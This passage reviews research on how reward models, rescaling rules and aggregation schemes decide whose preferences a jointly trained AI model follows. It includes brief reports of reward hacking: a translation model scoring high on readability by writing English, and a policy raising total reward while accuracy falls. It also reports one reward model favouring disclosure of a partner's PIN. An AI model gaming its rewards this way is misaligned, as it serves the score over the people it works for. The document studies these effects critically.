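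In principle, a collector can reverse a majority even when everyone answers honestly, by choosing who answers which comparison. In one of their theorems, 27 people each rank three options, and every pair of options splits them 15 to 12. Each person answers only one comparison, so each pair gets nine answers. A collector who knows everyone's ranking can choose assignments that confirm or reverse the majority on any combination of pairs. A confirmed pair splits 7 to 2, and a reversed one splits 6 to 3 the other way. Large majorities are safer. With nine answers, no assignment can reverse a majority of 23 to 4, because only four people are on the other side.

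Liu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, in which a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the assignments before the collector started. This reduced the gap between the upward and downward video models from 7.0 to 2.8 points, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another image model, a drop of about 60% in both cases. The researchers still collected every rating.

Another rule grouped items by content and fixed how many each person judged from each group. For video, this left a gap of 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the groups were meaningless. It didn't help with text, where the estimated gaps were slightly larger than with meaningless groups and the intervals included zero. The researchers could also adjust the finished video model's scores to match a separate set of reference judgments. The fuller of the two adjustments left no clear effect on the flags, but it would give influence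 to whoever chose the reference set.

This matters most for auditing a shared model. Even if the consortium publishes how many judgments each organisation supplied, and the numbers are exactly as agreed, the company could have steered the result by running the annotation platform. To rule that out, the other two organisations would need to see the assignment rule and know what information it used. Steering made the text models trained on the larger dataset slightly worse at ranking unsafe responses above safe ones, but a contributor would notice this only if it could compare the model with one trained on well-assigned judgments.

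These experiments cover only models that score content. Nobody used the steered scores to train a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the shift would appear in a chatbot's answers.

### When more labels don't help

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that predict how a particular person would rate a piece of text, using that person's other ratings and often other people's too. Across 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms, predictions were noticeably better for people who tended to agree with others, but not for people who had supplied more ratings. This seems at first to contradict the findings above about volume.

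For each person, the researchers calculated how often other people had rated the same texts differently and what proportion of the texts the person had left unrated. They then related both figures to the algorithm's squared error on ratings it had not seen, as a fraction of the largest possible squared error. When a person's disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average, the error was 0.025 higher (interval 0.016 to 0.033). One standard deviation more unrated texts added only 0.001 (interval −0.001 to 0.003). This second interval is narrow, which is evidence that any effect of missing ratings is small. Its upper end is less than a fifth of the lower end of the interval for disagreement.

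This does not conflict with the theory of pooled training, because the algorithms can make a separate prediction for each person. If the company's annotators like an answer and the community organisation's members dislike it, the algorithm can predict both opinions correctly. Pooled training gives the answer one score for both groups, and each group's share of the labels determines that score. The number of labels a person contributes can therefore greatly affect what the shared model does but have very little effect on how well an algorithm predicts that person's opinion.

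An algorithm can also predict conventional people's preferences from everyone else's ratings, so they need to supply few ratings themselves. This makes them lucky in Barry's sense. Other people's ratings can't substitute for those of someone with unusual views, and the results suggest that this person can't reliably make up for that by rating more texts.

The consortium could avoid pooling by fitting a separate reward model to each organisation's data. Lowmanstone and colleagues give some reason to worry that the reward model of the organisation with the most unusual preferences would be the least accurate. If so, the community organisation could avoid being outvoted but still have a reward model that represents it badly. This is an extrapolation, since the study makes predictions about individuals, and an organisation with 5,000 comparisons is in a different position. The study is also correlational,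 because the researchers compared people who happened to supply many or few ratings and did not delete anyone's ratings to see what changed.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should put more effort into guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably improve measured accuracy, but it could do more harm than good for a shared model, because guidelines can produce agreement by teaching annotators to set their own views aside.

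### Combinations nobody has tested

In these studies, the number of labels a group supplied was a poor guide to how the model treated it. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the majority gained little when it went from having twice as many annotators as the minority to having ten times as many. Ali and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both changed their models considerably without changing the people or their workloads. In both *MaxMin-RLHF* and the study of individual predictions, the people who did worst were those whose preferences differed from most other people's.

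None of the studies varied the contributors' compute, the quality of their reward models or the strength of the KL penalty. None involved real organisations that knew their influence was at stake and might have answered strategically. Each experiment varied either a group's share or the rule for combining ratings, but not both, although a consortium with unequal members has to deal with both.

Researchers could test this with Ali and colleagues' ratings. They could take four men's ratings for every woman's, train one model on all the ratings and a second on majority votes, and then ask men and women separately which model they prefer. Where men and women consistently disagreed, majority voting would give men more influence than their share of the ratings, so women should like the second model less.

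## Experiments on reward models of unequal quality

When contributors submit scores instead of labels, the server can give every reward model the same weight. The models' influence will still differ if one model's scores vary more widely than another's, or if one represents its contributor's preferences more accurately.

### How a wide spread of scores outweighs equal weights

Suppose the company's reward model scores the company's cautious answer, A, 3 points above the community organisation's practical answer, B, while the community organisation's model scores B 1 point above A. If each model gets half the weight, the average favours A by 1 point. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time at beta 1 and 99.995% of the time at beta 0.1.

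The server could instead rescale each model's scores before averaging them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The company's scores become +1 for A and −1 for B, and the community organisation's become −1 and +1. The averages for A and B are then both zero, so the policy follows the starting model's leaning.

Whether the tie is fairer depends on why the gaps differed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps mean that about 95% of the company's annotators would pick A and about 73% of the community organisation's would pick B. If those figures are right, rescaling ignores the stronger agreement among the company's annotators. But a reward model trained on little data may produce small gaps because it can't predict its annotators well. Without rescaling, the community organisation's annotators could agree as strongly as the company's and still lose because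 their reward model is worse.

The gap may also come only from differences in scale. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared eight public reward models in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* and found that they do not score on a common scale.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that samples several answers and rewards the better ones, doesn't solve this problem. It adds up the rewards for each answer and only then rescales the totals. The rescaled total, called the advantage, sets how strongly training favours that answer. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ for a large group of answers:

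$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1, the correlations with the total are 0.98 and 0.20. If two contributors' scores are exactly opposed, as in the example, the correlations are +1 and −1. Training then works entirely against the contributor whose scores have the narrower spread, even if the two spreads differ only slightly.

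Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote in English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability because its sentence contained no difficult Japanese words. When the researchers rescaled each reward separately, both scores rose slightly. An AI judge preferred these translations to the original model's in 69% of comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

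### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reward models put on the same overall scale can still differ in spread. A model may separate responses well in general but give nearly equal scores to the ones that the policy being trained tends to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term reward variance for the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

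Training makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all responses score about the same, there is almost nothing to adjust, and earlier work had shown that the gradient nearly vanishes. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher-order derivatives do too, so training can't speed up quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

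Accuracy offers no protection, because it measures only how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that misranks almost every pair can be fast. The inaccurate model gives one very good response a far higher score than everything else. Training finds that response quickly, and mistakes about the others hardly matter. (This proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.)

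In their main experiment, an existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers used it to label pairs of responses and trained new reward models on those labels. Some pairs came from the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and others from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

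| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the reward models tested, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise better, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because an inaccurate model eventually causes the true reward to level off or fall.

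The first and third rows matter most for a consortium. Both models were trained on the same number of prompts, but the first has twice the variance, and so about 1.4 times the spread. A company that can keep paying annotators to judge the shared model's latest responses would gain this advantage over a community organisation that reuses old comparisons. If the two want opposite things, an equal-weight sum of their rewards favours the company's preferences. This is an inference from Razin and colleagues' results, because they trained with one reward model at a time.

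More resources do not always give a contributor's reward model higher variance. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, and the one with the lowest score on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training policies with it raised its own scores the most but did not produce a matching gain in true reward. If contributors' reward models were added together, a poor one like this could outweigh better ones. Which reward model worked best also depended on the starting policy, so whoever chooses that policy may unintentionally favour one contributor.

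### The 2026 dispute over the remedy

Researchers disagree about what to do when some rewards vary more than others. The methods below combine objectives such as correctness, format and length, all of which a single response can satisfy. Rival contributors to a consortium may want incompatible answers, so any conclusion about them drawn from these methods is an inference.

Like Ichihara and colleagues' method, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward separately within a prompt's group of responses and then adds the results. It also rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. In the two-answer example, GDPO produces the tie. Liu, Dong and colleagues were mainly concerned about lost information. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, ordinary GRPO gives a response the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both. GDPO doubles the advantage when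 the response wins on both.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, go the other way and give more weight to rewards with a wider spread. If $w_k$ is the nominal weight of reward $k$ and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation within the group, its new weight is

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

DVAO applies these weights to the separately rescaled scores. In the example, the company gets 75% and the community organisation 25%, so answer A scores higher. DVAO always ranks the responses to a prompt as the raw weighted sum would, because multiplying a rescaled score by its standard deviation undoes the rescaling. The only difference is that DVAO makes the update smaller when contributors disagree. In the example, ordinary GRPO gives the two answers advantages of +1 and −1, while DVAO gives +0.5 and −0.5.

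The third method, AMRP, moves weight towards rewards that are falling behind. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) set each weight by multiplying three signals. One is high when the reward's average is below the others', one when the reward is unstable, and one when it has stopped improving. They were responding to runs in which a policy learned the easy objectives at the expense of the hard one. Over five steps of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%.

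The table shows the accuracy that each paper reports in selected tests.

| Test | Plain sum of rewards | GDPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO's test, using software tools (1.5 billion parameters) | 30.2% | 32.8% | – |
| DVAO's test, using software tools (7 billion) | 58.4% | 60.1% | 63.0% (DVAO) |
| DVAO's test, mathematics (4 billion) | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% (DVAO) |
| AMRP's test, mathematics (4 billion) | 37.5% | 52.5% | 60.7% (AMRP) |

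In DVAO's mathematics test, GDPO left the model less accurate than it had been before training, while in AMRP's it beat the plain sum by 15 points. Separate rescaling probably didn't cause the collapse in DVAO's test, because a version without the final rescaling across the batch reached 38.8% there. Yet in GDPO's own experiments, this final step made training more stable. The two mathematics tests used different models and settings, so they don't show which method is better in general.

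The untrained model already scored 55.9%, so much of AMRP's gain over the plain sum comes from avoiding the drop in score that the plain sum caused. AMRP also did worse on the other objectives. Its format score was 70, compared with 94 for the plain sum, and its length score was lower by about as much.

In the GDPO experiments, when the researchers cut the weight of an easy reward for short answers from 1 to 0.5, the model kept to the length limit about as well as before. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. This matters for any consortium that negotiates over weights. If the company wants short answers and the community organisation wants accurate details of free local care, the company's wish is much easier to satisfy, so the company might get its way early in training even with half the weight.

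Making the easy reward conditional worked better. When the model trained with GDPO got the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A consortium could similarly count the company's score only when the community organisation's score passed some threshold, which would be close to giving the community organisation a veto.

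### Helping a weak reward model can amplify its noise

When a reward model's scores have a narrow spread, the differences between them may reflect a real but weakly expressed preference, or mostly noise, and GDPO amplifies both. Suppose a user asks how to fill in a form, and the community organisation's members don't care which of two answers the model gives. Their reward model might still score one answer 0.01 higher by chance. With only two responses, rescaling turns the scores into +1 and −1, the same as for a strong preference.

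*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. Dividing by the standard deviation creates a minimum level of noise in the training signal, which is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the community organisation's scores had a third of the company's spread, their variance would be a ninth as large and their minimum noise nine times as high, other things being equal. The proof covers one prompt at a time and doesn't deal with competing contributors.

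A less drastic remedy is to rescale each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation that the server measures before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this because the spread of rewards fluctuates early in training. For a consortium, it would put the reward models on a common scale overall, but each contributor would still count for more on questions where its scores differ sharply, and the 0.01 gap would stay small. Contributors would need to agree on the sample used to measure the spread, because it would affect everyone's influence.

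DVAO avoids amplifying noise by treating a narrow spread of scores as a sign of noise and giving that reward less weight. This is reasonable for correctness or format, where a spread of zero often means that every response passed or every response failed, so there is nothing to learn. But it would further reduce the influence of a community organisation whose reward model was weak only because the organisation couldn't afford more data.

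AMRP could help that organisation a great deal. If the company's average reward is 0.8, the community organisation's is 0.4, and the other two signals are equal, the published settings give the community organisation 81% of the weight. This would help a contributor that the model really serves badly. But a reward model that gives low or erratic scores to everything would also get extra weight, whatever its contributor thought of the answers.

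This also makes cheating easy. Unless the server controlled the scale, the company could recover its half of the weight by subtracting 0.4 from all its scores, which would not change its rankings. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid, and they leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work.

### When a contributor's weight serves a poor proxy

Even a perfect rescaling rule equalises only how strongly each reward model pushes the policy. A contributor still loses influence when its reward model misjudges what its members want, and Razin and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much. Suppose each correct ranking moves the policy one unit towards what a contributor wants and each mistake moves it one unit away. The reward model trained on the policy's own responses is right 66.0% of the time, so its net push is 32% of the maximum.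 The one trained only on the public dataset is right 58.7% of the time, so its net push is 17%. At equal weight and equal spread, a contributor using the first model would therefore get almost twice as much useful influence as one using the second.

The second contributor might not notice this, because its reward model is right 76.2% of the time on the public dataset, which would suggest a net push of 52%. A small organisation that checks its reward model only against its old comparisons could greatly overestimate how well that model represents it during training. It should also have its members judge some of the shared model's current responses.

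Giving more weight to a contributor with a poor reward model can make the problem worse, because the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. The contributor would have a lot of effective influence but a low alignment score.

### Borrowed reward models have opinions of their own

A contributor with little data may use a public reward model or train one from a public language model. Either choice brings in values that the contributor's members did not supply.

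*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. The reward models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

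Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the other to "Love". The researchers found the same contrast in the original language models, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of data, the difference persisted. If the community organisation fine-tuned one of these models on its 5,000 comparisons, the model might therefore keep some of its original leaning. The study looked at one-word answers, though, so it doesn't show how much the leaning would matter in medical advice.

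*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) is a more direct test of whose opinions reward models favor. It converted the scores that seven open reward models gave to survey answers into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models' results were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The order of the groups, from best to worst match, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Switching to another public reward model may therefore not help a group whose opinions are poorly matched.

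On a second, more international dataset, overall agreement with respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice of reward model affected this figure more than the choice of group did. Part of that difference may again come from the spread of scores. A reward model with small gaps between its scores gives the possible answers similar percentages, which will resemble the responses of any divided population. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

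Elle tried three kinds of prompt that told reward models which group to represent, but most models matched the group better without the prompts. A community organisation therefore can't expect to adapt a public reward model to its members by describing them in a prompt.

Better public reward models may not solve the problem either. Song and colleagues tested their eight reward models on research abstracts from eight disciplines, which they assumed were equally good, and every model gave some disciplines significantly higher average scores than others. The gap between the highest and lowest discipline ranged from 10% to 263% of a model's average score. The two models with the best benchmark results had the smallest gaps, but these percentages are unreliable because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score would change the percentages without changing which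 abstracts a model prefers.

The evidence on dialect is more worrying. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The study used rules to translate 1,843 benchmark items into African American Language from what it calls White Mainstream English, then checked whether each model still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model favoured a refusal when the user asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, but favoured revealing the PIN when the same exchange was in African American Language.

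All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of a response, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Some of this gap may be a penalty for awkward translation, since speakers who checked part of the translation method rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear difference. But these texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score.

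When the prompt itself was in African American Language, all 17 reward models still scored a reply in mainstream English higher. Some speakers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend. If the community organisation's members write in African American Language, a borrowed reward model could misjudge which answers help them, and a larger share of the weight would increase the effect of those mistakes.

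## Experiments with federated preference aggregation

Even when contributors' scores are on the same scale, the server has to combine the scores for each response into one. Researchers have tested several rules for this, mostly on small language models and with survey populations in place of real contributors.

### Four rules, four different winners

Suppose the three organisations score four candidate responses from 0 to 1. The columns on the right show the combined score under each rule.

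| Response | Company | University | Community organisation | Average | Alpha of −5 | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Averaging favours A, which two organisations like very much and the third dislikes. The minimum rule favours C, because nobody scores it below 0.6. Between these two lies a family of rules that Srewa and colleagues take from 2024 work by Park and co-authors:

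$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the average. Large negative values of $\alpha$ bring it close to the minimum, and large positive values bring it close to the maximum. At $\alpha = -5$, the formula favours B, a compromise that still gives the company and the university most of what they want.

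Averaging, the minimum and the alpha rule all treat the three organisations identically, yet they favour three different responses.

The adaptive column shows the result of APPA's rule, supposing that the community organisation's scores have averaged 0.6 so far and the others' 0.8. Because the model has served the community organisation worst, the rule favours D, the response that the company and the university like least.

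### How APPA sets the weights

In APPA, the server first fine-tunes the language model on the most common answer to each survey question. It then repeats the cycle of scoring and updating described earlier, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The server also keeps a running record of each group's scores:

$$h_g^{t} = 0.8\,h_g^{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar{r}_g^{\,t}$$

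where $\bar{r}_g^{\,t}$ is group $g$'s average score in round $t$. In the next round, the group's weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight, or 7.4 times as much if the gap is 0.2. The combined score for a response is $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$. The resemblance to the alpha formula is a little misleading. With equal positive weights, this formula gives a slightly higher score to a response that one group loves than to one that all groups like equally, so only the difference between the weights protects badly served groups.

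APPA goes back to plain averaging when the groups' scores are nearly equal, which it defines as a fairness index of at least 0.99. The index is the average over questions of $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. It equals 1 if all groups give the same scores.

In the example, the community organisation starts with 79% of the weight. After a whole round of responses like D, the three records would move to 0.68, 0.70 and 0.66, and the organisation's weight would fall to 40%. Response A would then have the highest combined score. The adaptive rule therefore evens out the groups' scores over time and across questions, rather than finding a compromise on each one.

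### What the adaptive rule achieved

Srewa and colleagues tested the rules on two collections of survey questions. GlobalQA has 2,554 questions that the Pew Research Center asked in many countries, and each country counts as one group. OpinionQA covers the United States, with groups defined by traits such as religion, income and political party. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. One task was to estimate what share of people would choose each answer to a question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the EU. The other was to rank the answers by popularity.

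The table shows Gemma-2-2B's average score across all groups, followed by its score for the worst-served group. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained model | Averaging | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, shares | 0.682 / 0.672 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
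| OpinionQA, shares | 0.763 / 0.658 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |

The paper's main result is that the adaptive rule improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure matches the second row, where the adaptive rule scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. But the untrained model had already scored 0.434, so most of the 28% difference arose because averaging lowered the score. In Gemma's other three tests, the gain over averaging was between 2% and 4%.

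The adaptive rule didn't always give the best results. When Qwen3-0.6B estimated shares on OpinionQA, the minimum rule reached an average score of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues suggest that such a small model responds too weakly for the weights to steer it. On OpinionQA's ranking task, the adaptive rule didn't give the worst-served group its best score with any of the three models. That group scored higher under the minimum rule with Llama, and before any reinforcement learning with Gemma and Qwen.

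The minimum rule is meant to protect the worst-served group but produces poor results for it, probably because the rule takes the lowest score separately for each response. A different group can determine the score on every question, so no group gets sustained help. MaxMin-RLHF instead finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the model for that group.

The adaptive rule also beat averaging on the average score in three of Gemma's four tests, which is harder to explain. Averaging trains the model to raise that score, so if training had reached the optimum, moving weight between groups could only have lowered it. Some of APPA's advantage therefore probably comes from how training progressed rather than from fairer weights.

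The size of the weights supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, Gemma's worst-served country on GlobalQA scored only 0.007 below the average, which would give it about 7% more weight than a typical country. On OpinionQA the gap was 0.121, which would give the worst-served group more than three times the weight of a typical group. Yet the worst-served group's gain over averaging was larger on GlobalQA (0.031) than on OpinionQA (0.019). The paper reports one score for each combination of model and rule, with no measure of variation between runs, so chance could explain some of these differences.

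The fairness index is even less informative. On GlobalQA's share-estimation task, averaging scores almost exactly 0.030 lower on the index than the minimum rule in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three measures. It is unclear why the gap would be so constant across separate training runs.

An earlier version of the adaptive rule may hardly have operated in some tests. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes a server that switched to averaging once the fairness index reached 0.9. After fine-tuning, the index was already 0.98 or 0.97 on two of the measures used to compare predicted shares. Training with those measures gave largely identical results for the adaptive rule and averaging, as one would expect if the adaptive weights were never used.

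The same study's ranking results were mixed. With the position-based score that APPA later used, the adaptive rule had the highest average, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for averaging, but its worst-served group scored 0.45 compared with 0.47. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst-served group's score, but its table lists that figure as the average.)

### The predictor that speaks for every group

During APPA's training, all scores come from a predictor rather than from people. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained this predictor on Pew survey data in *PluralLLM*. It takes a few of a group's known survey answers and predicts how the group would answer another question. The groups train it together with FedAvg. On groups that took no part in the training, it scored about 4% better than a version trained centrally. *PluralLLM* also reports that it converged 46% faster, but this compares 634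 federated rounds, each including six local passes over the data, with 1,180 central passes.

FedAvg weights organisations by annotation volume, so volume matters again when the predictor is trained. If the three organisations used APPA with plain averaging, each would have a third of the weight when the server combined scores, but the community organisation would have only 5% of the weight in training the predictor that produces its scores. The predictor can still give each organisation different scores, because it takes some of that organisation's own answers as input. However, it would learn how to interpret those answers mostly from the company's data.

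GlobalQA has many gaps because each country answered only some of the questions, and the predictor fills in the missing answers. The predictor also supplies the target in the evaluation, so its mistakes affect the alignment scores too. If it ignored all differences between countries, it would predict the same answers for every country, and every aggregation rule would look perfectly fair. PluralLLM doesn't ignore all these differences, but any tendency to predict typical answers for unusual groups would hide the disagreements that the experiment is meant to study.

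APPA's comparison of rules also gives every group the same nominal weight, whatever its population or how much data it supplied. The experiments therefore test what happens when equal contributors have different opinions, not when one contributor has more resources. Those opinions may not conflict very sharply, since Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier study that the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

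A contributor can cheat adaptive weights the same way it can cheat AMRP, by lowering all its scores to gain weight. If all three organisations honestly gave scores averaging 0.8, the fairness index could be close to 1 and the server would use a plain average. The company could subtract 0.2 from every score it sent, which could pull the index down to about 0.98, switch on the adaptive weights and eventually give it 79% of the weight. APPA's experiments avoid this problem because all groups use the same frozen predictor, but real contributors who supplied their own reward models would be able to lower their scores and would have a reason to do so.

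### Votes between clusters

Wu and colleagues combine votes instead of scores. In the basic version of their method, contributors jointly train one selector, a small model that picks the better of two responses. An extension called FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors. Periodically, each contributor tests all of them on some of its own comparisons and joins the cluster for the selector that best predicts its choices. The server keeps the clusters equal in size by moving contributors from overfull clusters to their next-best selector. When the selectors disagree about a pair of responses, the majority decides.

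This keeps a minority's selector from being diluted, but the minority can still be outvoted. If 80 of 100 contributors prefer one kind of answer and FedBiscuit sorts all 100 perfectly into five clusters, the majority has four selectors and the minority has one, so the majority wins every vote on which the two groups differ. In a consortium with one selector per organisation, the company would lose whenever the other two organisations agreed against it, even though it supplied 80% of the comparisons.

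Wu and colleagues found that clustering helped only sometimes. On a summarisation dataset with 53 annotators, one selector usually did better than several. For example, with the smallest selector model, Gemma-2B's summaries beat human ones 86.7% of the time after training with one selector, 78.5% with three and 74.0% with five. The researchers point out that these annotators had met regularly to reach a consensus, so there was little disagreement to preserve. On general questions, with 200 simulated contributors, LLaMA-2-7B did best with three selectors, but the advantage over one was within the margin of error. AI judges rated overall quality in both tests, so the results don't show whose preferences prevailed.

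### When contributors use different reward models

In one experiment by Nourzad and colleagues, half the contributors used a different reward model, which is closer to a real consortium. In their method, FIRM, each contributor balances helpfulness and harmlessness before sending an update. The contributor calculates a gradient for each quality and looks for the weighted average of the two with the smallest length. If the gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the longer one gets 10% of the weight and the shorter one 90%. In ordinary GRPO, by contrast, the reward with the wider spread dominates.

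If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, they nearly cancel out when blended. The model then barely changes from the starting model, which gives an advantage to whoever chose it. FIRM also adds a term that keeps the weights stable, and the designers can adjust it to favour one quality.

FIRM does all this within each contributor, before the server takes a plain average. When half of the contributors switched to a different helpfulness reward model, the balance between the two qualities hardly changed and both rewards kept rising, which is good evidence that training was stable. But Nourzad and colleagues did not report which of the two helpfulness reward models the final model followed more closely. They could find out by scoring its answers with each reward model and comparing the scores with those of models trained on only one of them.

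### One number from each worker

*EGGROLL-IPO*, by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, needs only a single number from each worker. It uses evolution strategies, in which workers try small random changes to the model and report how well each one did. The server then moves the model towards the changes that did best. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) made this practical for models with billions of parameters by restricting the random changes to a very simple form. Workers need hardware that can run the model, but they don't have to calculate gradients or send large updates.

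The result depends on how workers turn preferences into that number. If they report +1 or −1 for each comparison, training follows the Borda scores described earlier. Lamerton and colleagues instead use a loss meant to produce the maximal lottery, the mix of responses that is also the goal of NLHF. In three controlled experiments, this loss outperformed reporting +1 or −1.

The method therefore shares NLHF's drawback for minorities, since the larger of two sides always gets its favourite, even if it is only slightly larger. If the server counted every number equally, a contributor that ran enough copies of the model to send more than half the numbers would become the larger side. Taking part requires far fewer resources with this method, but contributors with more compute could still gain more influence unless the server limited how many numbers each could send.

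### Changing the size of the groups

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a group's size matters in federated alignment. Its method, FedVPA-GP, summarises each contributor's preferences in a short list of numbers. Contributors jointly train one selector that takes this list as an extra input, so it can judge the same pair of answers differently for different contributors. The server then trains a language model that also uses the list to adjust its answers.

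The experiment had ten simulated contributors. Some had only helpfulness comparisons, and the others had only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of a fixed baseline on each quality.

| Helpfulness contributors out of ten | FedBiscuit, helpfulness | FedBiscuit, harmlessness | FedVPA-GP, helpfulness | FedVPA-GP, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
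| 8 | 51.2% | 70.2% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 49.1% | 72.1% | 68.1% | 87.1% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 75.1% | 66.5% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 75.5% | 65.6% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 78.2% | 64.9% | 90.3% |

With FedBiscuit, cutting the number of helpfulness contributors from eight to two lowers the helpfulness win rate by 7 points and raises the harmlessness win rate by 8. With FedVPA-GP, both changes are about 3 points. Personalisation therefore reduces the effect of group size by about half or more. Some effect seems to remain, but it is not much larger than the paper's margins of 1 to 2 points for the even split.

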